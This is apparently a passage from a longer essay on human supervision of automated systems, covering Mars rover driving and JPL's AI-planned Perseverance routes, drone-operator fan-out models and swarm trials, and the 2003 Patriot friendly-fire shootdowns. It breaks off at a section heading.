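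Synergy also seems hard to achieve. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

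A conscientious reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose an AI system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and the reviewer corrects half of the 50 errors but also overrules 4 per cent of the correct answers. She fixes 25 cases and spoils 38, so accuracy falls from 95 to 93.7 per cent. At that rate of detection, she would improve accuracy only if she overruled fewer than about 2.6 per cent of the correct answers. This limit gets stricter as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil.

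## Mars rovers commanded once a day

The drivers of a Mars rover have hours to plan each drive and no way to interrupt it. Radio signals take 8 to 42 minutes to get to Mars and back, and the drivers usually have one chance a day to send commands. They supervise almost entirely before the rover moves and after it stops. On the Moon, where the delay is only a few seconds, the Soviet Union steered its rovers by hand from Earth.

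### Driving on the Moon

Lunokhod 1 landed in 1970 and drove 10.5 km in almost 11 months, according to Scientific Russia's *10 ноября 1970 года в СССР запустили научную космическую станцию «Луна-17»*. Lunokhod 2 followed in 1973 and covered about 39 km, according to The Planetary Society's *Trundling Across the Moon*.

Eighteen officers passed the selection tests and went to a space communications centre at Simferopol, in Crimea, to learn to drive the rover (Ruaviation, 2019). According to Spaceflight Histories, two crews of five worked alternating two-hour shifts. One man steered with a joystick, while the others navigated, pointed the radio antenna, monitored the rover's systems and commanded the crew. They practised on a ground with 54 craters and about 160 rocks.

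The rover sent its driver one still picture every 7 to 20 seconds, while a signal took about three seconds to make the round trip. At 20 centimetres per second, the rover would travel 60 centimetres during the signal delay but up to 4 metres between pictures. A driver who was unsure could stop and wait for the next picture, much as Ferrell's operators did with their move-and-wait method.

Lunokhod 2 lasted only about four months. According to Smithsonian Magazine, repeated testing before launch had shortened the life of its communications system, and its drivers compensated by driving much faster. They averaged almost 10 km a month. Perseverance, NASA's newest Mars rover, has averaged about 0.7 km a month, although it also spends many days studying rocks.

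### One day's plan

By Ferrell's rule, a task with ten waits takes about half a minute longer over a direct link to the Moon. If the operator can send commands only once a day, ten waits take ten days. *Planetary Rover Systems* (Maimone, 2009) attributes the daily limit to the scheduling of the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to reach its distant spacecraft. So the rover drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) write a program for the whole day.

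*Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes how drivers commanded Spirit and Opportunity, twin rovers that landed in 2004, once a day. At the end of each *sol*, or Martian day, the rover sent back pictures and data. The drivers typically asked for eight to twelve pairs of pictures of the ground ahead, which software turned into a three-dimensional model. The rover then slept from about 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. Mars time while people on Earth planned. Their shifts started 40 minutes later each day because a sol is that much longer than an Earth day (Astronomy, *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet*).

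The science team said what it wanted to examine, and the engineers worked out what the rover had the time, power and memory to do. If the target was a rock, the drivers simulated the robotic arm to find where the rover should stand. Then they measured the obstacles, chose a route, wrote the commands and ran them in a simulation. In the first months they needed up to 10 hours to plan a drive of 20 to 40 metres. Later they could often plan a drive of more than 100 metres in 2 to 4 hours, although a difficult hillside could take several hundred commands.

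Many commands were conditional, like the force test in NUT-OFF. For example, the rover might drive in 30-centimetre steps while it was more than 1.3 metres from a rock, then in 10-centimetre steps until it was within 1.1 metres. From 2.15 metres, it would take three long steps and two short ones and stop at 1.05 metres, within reach of the arm. The drivers didn't need to predict how much the wheels would slip.

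On its 436th sol, Spirit climbed a slope between obstacles the drivers had marked, then went behind a ridge onto ground the planning pictures didn't show. It drove about 30 metres before the allotted time ran out. Wheel slip averaged 18 per cent over the marked part of the climb and peaked at 87 per cent. The drivers then used new pictures from beyond the ridge to compare the actual route with the plan.

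### Three ways to drive

Spirit and Opportunity had three main driving modes, and the drivers could combine the last two:

| Mode | How the rover estimates its position | Does it check for obstacles? | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind drive | Counts wheel turns | No | Up to 124 m an hour |
| Visual odometry | Compares pictures taken before and after each short step | No | Up to 10 m an hour |
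| Autonomous navigation (AutoNav) | Counts wheel turns | Yes | 10 to 36 m an hour |
| Visual odometry and AutoNav together | Compares pictures | Yes | About 6 m an hour |

The two slower modes took so long because the rover's 20-megahertz computer needed two or three minutes to process each pair of pictures. On easy ground, the drivers planned a blind drive as far as they could see clearly and used AutoNav after that. A rover could cover 50 metres blind in 25 minutes and another 20 metres with AutoNav in an hour. With AutoNav all the way, the same 70 metres might take two to seven hours, but the rover usually had power for no more than two hours of driving.

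AutoNav chose each short movement as follows:

1. The rover took a pair of pictures and used them to map the nearby ground in 20-centimetre squares.
2. Around each square, the computer fitted a flat disc 2.6 metres wide, slightly more than the rover needs to turn. It measured the disc's slope, the roughness of the ground and the height of any step.
3. It scored all three for safety and gave the square the lowest of the three scores.
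4. It added up the scores along each of 96 possible paths, giving extra weight to paths that led towards the goal or needed little change in steering.
5. The rover took the best path if its score was high enough. If not, it took pictures in the opposite direction and tried again. If it still found no acceptable path, it stopped for the day.

Taking the lowest score keeps a gentle slope from offsetting a large rock. But the method measures only the shape of the ground, so it can't distinguish firm soil from soft sand. People can often recognise sand in a picture, but they can't always tell how a rover will perform on it. Spirit once stopped making progress on a 16-degree slope, then slipped by only 20 per cent on a 19-degree slope a few metres further on. The drivers could see no difference between the two surfaces.

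### Limits that stop the rover

While the rover is driving, nobody on Earth can intervene in time. Maimone points out that there is "no kill switch", so the drivers have to decide beforehand what should make the rover stop.

The 2004 rovers could check their tilt, suspension angles and motor currents eight times a second. The drivers could also set a time limit and mark *keep-out zones* that the rover must not enter. In *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* (Biesiadecki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005), Opportunity's drivers recall that when they first took it down into Endurance Crater, they generally set the tilt limit just one degree above the tilt they expected. With this limit, the rover would stop almost at once if their map of the slope was wrong, but it never had to stop for that reason.

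A different limit did stop Opportunity in the same crater, near a boulder called Wopmay. The drivers had programmed the rover to stop halfway through the day's drive unless it was close enough to a planned point. It slid sideways along a buried slab of rock and missed the point, so the program ended the drive. If the rover had kept sliding during the second half, its solar panels could have hit the boulder.

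Stopping isn't always the best response. On the plains, if the suspension check detected that the rover had started to drive into a hole, the program could make the rover back up several metres and continue with AutoNav, which can detect holes.

### Five weeks in a sand ripple

In 2005, on sol 446, Opportunity was driving blind across a plain of low sand ripples, which had not caused trouble before. Its wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres, but the rover moved only 2 metres and the wheels sank more than halfway into the sand. The team took five weeks to get it out.

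Engineers measure slip like this:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels turned)

Slip here was 1 − 2/50, or 96 per cent. The rover estimated its position from its wheel turns, so it registered normal progress, much as NUT-OFF would register a nut as removed if the gripper slipped off it. Steve Squyres, the mission's lead scientist, explained in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that nobody checked the rate of forward progress on a blind drive. The team used that mode only on ground it considered very safe.

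The rovers could already measure slip with visual odometry. Spirit's drivers had been using it in the hills, where it had stopped the rover at over 90 per cent slip, with rocks about to fall into a wheel. After the burial, Opportunity's drivers checked for slip on the plains too. About five months later, Opportunity's wheels had turned far enough to cover 5 metres, but the rover had advanced only 4, when visual odometry detected 44 per cent slip and stopped it. That recovery took one day.

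Each measurement took two or three minutes, about as long as driving 5 metres blind, so checking every 5 metres would at least halve the rover's speed. The drivers also had to set a limit on wheel slip. In early tests on slopes they tried 40 per cent, but this stopped the rover too readily, so they raised the limit until only almost complete slippage would end a drive. They were still adjusting it in 2008. Mars Daily's *Opportunity Slipping Like A Dune Buggy* (2008) reports that they loosened it that year to give Opportunity another chance at a sandy ridge.

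### How much of the driving is autonomous

| Rover | Landed | Distance | Share driven with autonomous navigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sojourner | 1997 | 0.1 km | Little, but no published percentage |
| Spirit | 2004 | 7.7 km | About 5%, for the twins together |
| Opportunity | 2004 | 45.2 km | About 5%, for the twins together |
| Curiosity | 2012 | About 38 km | About 6% |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 45.22 km by 11 October 2026 | Over 90% |

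Perseverance's distance and the 2004 rovers' share come from collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Curiosity's distance comes from Dent's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance* (2026), and its share comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

Sojourner was the first rover able to drive itself on another planet, but its operators were cautious and seldom let it. Opportunity's operators seem to have used autonomy less as time went on. By sol 410 the rover had driven more than 1,100 of its 4,260 metres with hazard avoidance, or about 26 per cent. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of only 2.4 km for Opportunity's whole life. If the two counts are comparable, the rover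 used hazard avoidance for about 3 per cent of the remaining 41 km.

Speed probably explains much of the jump with Perseverance. The older rovers had to stop while their computers processed pictures, but Perseverance can process them while driving. JPL gives it a top speed of 120 metres an hour with AutoNav, compared with about 20 for Curiosity. The drivers therefore no longer lose most of a day's distance when they choose the safer mode. On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, beating its previous one-day record of 347.7 metres.

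Perseverance is less independent than the figure "over 90 per cent" can make it sound. Verma and colleagues counted the distance over which AutoNav had evaluated the ground, which was 88 per cent of the first 17.7 km. People still decided where the rover should go and which areas to avoid. NASA says AutoNav doesn't detect sand on its own, so planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones.

### Routes planned by an AI model

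People also normally choose the *waypoints*, the fixed points along a route where the rover starts new instructions. In December 2025, JPL tried giving this job to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

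Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers gave the model data and lessons from years of rover driving. The model then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rovers' programming language.

To check the plans, JPL engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the routes using pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not been given. These pictures gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more finely and made other minor changes.

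JPL announced that the AI created the route without input from human route planners and used the same imagery and data they rely on. Anthropic's account doesn't fit either claim very well, since the drivers made changes and had pictures that the model lacked. Those pictures also made the review more useful, because someone with only the orbital images might have missed the same ripples.

Perseverance completed both drives, but this is limited evidence that the routes were good. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing possible paths as it went, so it could have steered around an obstacle the plan had missed. Anthropic says JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time, but Anthropic has an interest in the result, and neither its account nor JPL's gives measured planning times with and without the model. If the method becomes routine, Bainbridge's question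 about practice will apply to the drivers too, because they will review more routes and draw fewer.

### Why this kind of supervision works

A Mars rover moves slowly and can stand still. Maimone says that even faults nobody planned for leave the 2004 rovers in a safe state. The rovers' limits are meant to stop them while they still have enough power and can communicate, so the team can spend a day, or five weeks, deciding what to do.

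The drivers can set strict limits because stopping loses little time. If a false alarm delays the rover by one day and a burial delays it by 35, a limit that prevents one burial saves time overall even if it also causes 30 unnecessary stops. This calculation leaves out the time spent on the measurements and assumes that the rover stops before it is stuck.

A long planning period also gives people time to find mistakes in a plan by testing it in a simulator, and lets many people review it. Biesiadecki and colleagues' 2007 paper names fifteen drivers for two rovers, including its three authors, although they may not all have worked on the mission at once. The mission also had scientists and other engineers, so there were many people for each rover, the reverse of having one person supervise many drones.

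The drivers could also learn from a single incident. After a potato-sized rock jammed one of Spirit's wheels, they told the rover to check for slip the next time it reached similar ground. They could make a change like that in days or weeks, while an update to the rover's software took months or years.

But stopping keeps a rover safe only if the ground beneath it is safe. In 2009 Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

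## One operator for many drones and missiles

Each Mars rover has many supervisors, and military drones have often needed several operators each. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes an effort by the armed forces to reverse this ratio, so that one person can run several uninhabited aerial vehicles (UAVs). Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, write that this would cut operating costs, extend what people can do, and make the systems more effective.

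Companies have a similar motive. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the robotics professor Julie Adams says that delivery firms would like one person to be responsible for a hundred drones or more. Suppose an operator earns $60 an hour and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. Her pay adds $20 to the cost of each delivery if she supervises one drone, $1 if she supervises 20, and 20 cents if she supervises 100. Most of the saving comes from the first few drones, and going from 20 to 100 saves only another 80 cents per delivery.

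### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Neglect time* is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to an acceptable standard. *Fan-out* is the number of machines she can supervise effectively. Olsen and Goodrich's estimate of it, originally meant for robots on the ground, is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

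Each drone flies alone for the neglect time (NT) and then occupies the operator for the interaction time (IT), so one cycle lasts NT + IT. With N drones, the operator has N × IT of work per cycle. She can keep up as long as this work takes no longer than the cycle, so the largest N is (NT + IT) / IT, or NT / IT + 1.

If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 10/2 + 1 = 6. While one drone flies alone, the operator has time to attend to five others, and the "+ 1" counts the first drone.

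This assumes the drones are identical, work independently and need help one after another at perfectly even intervals. It also keeps the operator busy all the time.

### When several drones need help at once

Real requests for help don't take turns. Suppose that the neglect time is still 10 minutes on average and the interaction time 2 minutes, but both vary at random. A standard queueing calculation, the kind engineers use for one mechanic looking after several machines, then gives these results:

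| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she starts on a request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32% | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 78 seconds |
| 5 | 72% | 119 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 171 seconds |

With six drones, each request waits almost three minutes for two minutes of help, even though the operator is idle about a fifth of the time. She can't use that idle time to deal with problems that haven't happened yet.

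A three-minute wait may be only a nuisance for a delivery drone that can hover, but Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan point out that in a military operation it could mean missing the time set for reaching a target.

### Retargeting missiles in flight

Experiments with simulated cruise missiles suggest that operators get into difficulty well before they are busy all the time. Earlier versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk flew to the target set at launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away, and a controller can redirect it in flight to a more urgent target or use it to replace a missile that has failed.

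Cummings describes a simulator for this job with two screens, one of which shows a map of the missiles and targets. The controller watches the missiles' progress and redirects them when the situation changes, but doesn't steer them.

Cummings and Guerlain used a two-screen simulation to test 42 Navy personnel supervising 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, people did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and had worse situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They suggested that performance falls significantly once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

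The percentage of time the operator is busy is probably more useful than the number of missiles, because 16 missiles that seldom need new targets may be less work than 8 that often do. In the queueing example, a 70 per cent limit would allow four drones, since five would keep the operator busy 72 per cent of the time. But somebody has to decide what counts as busy, and an operator's thinking is harder to record than her mouse clicks.

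### Adding the waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the fan-out formula:

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

FO is fan-out. WTQ is the time a drone waits in the queue while the operator helps another one. WTSA is the time it waits because she has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. Σ means the sum of all waits of that kind. WTI is the time the drone waits while she works out what to do and sends the command. "IT(WTI)" means that the interaction time includes this wait, not that the two are multiplied.

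In the earlier example with four drones, the average wait in the queue was 78 seconds. With a neglect time of 600 seconds and an interaction time of 120, the fan-out is 600/(120 + 78) + 1, or about 4. If the operator also takes an average of 60 seconds to notice each request, the fan-out falls to 600/(120 + 78 + 60) + 1, or 3.3, so one operator can handle three drones rather than the six calculated with the original formula.

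The answer depends on how many drones the operator was controlling when the waits were measured. With six, the queue alone would give 600/(120 + 171) + 1, or 3.1. The formula is also strict about queues because it counts the same work twice. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. Time she loses by not noticing a problem isn't counted twice, because she isn't using it to help any drone. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as a more conservative upper limit and don't claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

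### The test with four simulated drones

Cummings and Mitchell tried the formula on 12 people. Nine were officers or in officer training, but none had operational experience with drones. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and the other with 13.

The computer gave four kinds of help, each to three people. The first was a table of times and tasks, the simplest of the four, and the second was a coloured timeline. The third also pointed out periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. In the fourth, the computer also showed the timeline, but it armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. This put the operator on the loop for firing, though she still had to change routes and plans.

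On average, Cummings and Mitchell recorded 82 seconds of waiting while the operator worked on a problem, 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds in which the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When they included the waits, the predicted fan-out for the harder session dropped by 36 per cent with the automatic firing system and by as much as 67 per cent with the others.

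The third kind of help backfired. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, overlooked drones that needed attention, and ended up with long queues. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators weren't effectively controlling even their four drones.

The comparison between versions is weak because each version had only three people. The importance of unnoticed problems is better supported, because it rests on all 12 people, but the measurement is debatable. The software recorded a loss of awareness when a drone needed help and the operator was inactive, so it could have included operators who had seen the problem and were thinking about it.

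A computer can sometimes warn operators when they are about to miss a hazard. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a model that used people's eye movements to predict when they would fail to keep a simulated drone out of a hazard area. Warnings at those moments halved the damage, compared with no warnings.

### A swarm in a mock town

An operator cannot manage a hundred drones by instructing each one separately. The OFFSET programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, had operators instruct groups instead. Oregon State University reported that DARPA wanted troops to be able to control scores of air and ground vehicles at a time.

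Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe the programme's final exercise, in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, with the vehicles and whatever they had found. A mission went roughly like this:

1. The team wrote a plan in advance, divided into phases.
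2. The commander started a phase, which sent groups of vehicles to examine buildings. They looked for printed tags that stood for enemies, bombs and pieces of intelligence.
3. When something new turned up, the commander chose a ready-made tactic, such as surveying a particular building. Software could then pick nearby vehicles with the right equipment.
4. Each vehicle planned its own route and tried to get around any others in its way. A drone that finished its job flew back by itself.
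5. If a vehicle stayed blocked, the commander could nudge it, give it a new destination or call it back.

In the Oregon State interview, Adams compares the tactics to the plays that a quarterback calls in American football and adjusts to the situation.

Group commands reduce the interaction time per drone. If one two-minute command sets 20 drones to work, the interaction time is 6 seconds per drone. With a neglect time of 600 seconds, the original formula gives a fan-out of 101. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET interface, in which the user makes the same gesture for ten rovers as for a hundred. The user draws on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should go, and the rovers spread themselves out to match.

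Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an unqualified yes, but their evidence supports a narrower answer. On the day they examine most closely, 16 November, one commander used 103 vehicles during a shift, but some were simulated. The commander had used 74 in the first 35 minutes, before the team added the simulated ones. In the exercise's largest shift, the team had 140 real vehicles ready for launch, but two commanders split the town between them and used 110 vehicles, including simulated ones.

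### What the workload measures showed

The commanders wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, a program combined the readings into a workload score and classified any score of 60 or more as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3 per cent) indicated overload. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

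Workload did not always rise with the number of vehicles. The longest overload came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Later in that shift, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the scores mostly stayed normal. The shift with the largest share of overloads, 9 per cent, had only 26 vehicles, all simulated. The next shift, under the other commander, also had 26 vehicles but no overloads.

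Interruptions and pressure seem to have mattered more. On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the commander intervened early to clear blocked vehicles instead of letting them get clear on their own. Overloads made up 16 per cent of the scores while the visitors were there and 5 per cent after they left. Both commanders said that picking vehicles one by one was hard work when they couldn't rely on the software to do it. One described "flying blind" when sending out vehicles whose positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

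The scores have a serious gap because the commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset. The program instead used a fixed value for visual workload, taken from a model of one person supervising one drone. A commander trying to follow dozens of moving vehicles could have been visually overloaded without any change in the score. But stress raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which probably made some physical workload scores too high. The true rate of overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3 per cent.

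Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it since 2017. The trial shows that two experts could direct a large swarm without long periods of measured overload, but not how a soldier with a few weeks' training would manage.

The commanders also relied on other people to change batteries, watch for safety problems and look after the communications. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. The swarm commander set the objectives and made the plan, and a separate swarm operator turned the plan into commands. A swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff filled the other roles. An army that counted only the commander would badly underestimate how many people it needed to run a swarm.

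### When the swarm changes size

Swarms also gain and lose members during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the person watching. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

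Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same, people tended to report the same workload or more after a small drop, and the same or less after a small rise. Someone watching 10 drones might therefore find the task harder after watching 12 than after watching 8. This pattern disappeared with larger changes, but people became less accurate when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones, and more accurate when it shrank by as much.

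The study by Hunt and colleagues is a reason to doubt that an operator has one fixed capacity. Her workload may depend on what she was doing a moment earlier, as well as on the task and the display. However, Hunt and colleagues call their results for small changes modest, and a computer could often watch for a missing drone instead.

### What fan-out leaves out

The queueing example assumed that each drone gets into trouble independently, but a gust of wind or a radio failure can affect many at once. On 17 November, in the strongest gusts the OFFSET team had ever flown in, drones of one older model began to fall almost immediately after launch. The commander couldn't send orders until the vehicles' data came back, and meanwhile teammates were asking for the drones to return. The average number of calls per hour is a poor guide to whether an operator can cope when many drones fail together.

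Operators also lose time when they switch between machines, because they have to remember what each one was doing and work out what has changed. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate this delay from the rest of the interaction time, since their software recorded which drone a person had selected but not when she had understood its situation. Engineers who measure interaction time with a single drone may miss the delay. If it adds 30 seconds to a two-minute interaction, the original formula gives five drones instead of six.

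The formula doesn't measure the quality of the operator's decisions either, unless the definition of acceptable performance includes it. Suppose the neglect time is 10 minutes and she spends two minutes checking each target before she approves an attack. Her fan-out is six. If she glances at each target for 10 seconds instead, her fan-out rises to 61, but she is more likely to miss a mistake. If the system fires unless she objects, she can let every 30-second veto period run out without looking. Her interaction time for those attacks is then zero, and the formula sets no limit on the number of drones she can supervise.

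## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and control of autonomous weapons

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can fire unless its operator objects, so a crew can approve an attack by doing nothing. In the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three airmen. Diplomats and lawyers now cite these shootdowns when arguing about how much control people should keep over weapons that choose their own targets.

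### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in the back of a truck, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. The computer tracks each object in the sky and displays a symbol that shows how it has classified the object. A battalion headquarters normally coordinates several batteries.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the Patriot system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares an engagement but can't fire until the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first kind of human role a gate and the second a switch. The two modes are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

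The logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley considered its rules too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

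In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley recalls that the Army came home overconfident. He warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble, but made no progress with the people who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar signals, heading towards them. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident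 to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, instantly killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

The British inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning only that it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. The battery's firing mode is less clear. According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone decided to fire. But Hawley writes that commanders left the system in automatic mode after this shootdown, which suggests that automatic mode was already normal.

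American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense". The investigators found no negligence.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby. They wanted a second look at each target before anything could fire. The computers could stay in automatic mode, which gave the system three possible settings:

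| Setting | What happens if nobody does anything | What makes it fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-automatic | No launch | An operator authorises the engagement |
| Automatic, launchers ready | Launch | The computer classifies an object as a threat |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | No launch | Someone makes a launcher ready while the computer has a threat on its list |

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a bombing mission. Near Karbala, two Patriot batteries and their command centre all registered an incoming ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that the display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on one of the batteries. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to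 ready," seconds before the predicted impact.

Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. In Baum and Laux's terms, the standby setting was a gate, and the director opened it without realising that the batteries could then fire automatically. White was killed. The crews saw the target disappear and celebrated, believing they had destroyed a missile.

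The official account differs on two points. According to the summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, with no suggestion of a misunderstanding, and the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track where there was nothing, and the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found the F/A-18 instead. The disagreement may be impossible to settle, since Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

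### Classification rules

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Each of the main ones would have needed a different remedy.

Programmers had based the Patriot's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile on the many such missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met those rules. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

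Even good rules would have produced many false alarms, because there were so few real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), in its review of Patriot's performance, counted 9 engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported about 41 false missiles and 9 real ones, and about four in five of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knew only that the computer classified 99.9 per cent of aircraft correctly would not have known that most of its missile warnings were false.

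The rate of false alarms may have been higher. Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battalion, reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Before the invasion, he watched soldiers in Kuwait prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at them not to shoot. The supposed missile was a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had already had similar trouble, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

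### Missing identification signals

Military aircraft carry a device called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which answers coded radio queries. The Tornado's ground crew had checked the IFF's encrypted signal, Mode 4, before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the device had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that didn't trigger a warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but to use it the crew would have had to know that the device had failed.

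The battery could query Mode 4 but hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had disabled the whole device, the missing codes might have made no difference.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout the war and in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Under a rule that treats the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, an equipment failure can make a friendly aircraft appear hostile.

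### Isolation and false agreement

The battery that shot down the Tornado was waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", and found that the problem was widespread.

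Better links would not necessarily have saved White, because the two batteries and the command centre in his case were in contact, and each crew's report made the others more confident. Suppose each radar shows a false missile one time in 100. If the errors are independent, both radars will be wrong together only once in 10,000 times. But if the same interference or software fault affects both, they may be wrong together almost once in 100, and the second report adds hardly any information. The operators seem to have assumed that the errors of two similar radars were independent.

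The operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs reports that the missiles launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles further south, another battery also displayed a missile symbol for what was actually the other F/A-18 in White's formation. Its officers had more time, and despite an order to launch, they delayed, examined the flight data, and held their fire.

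### Training to trust the display

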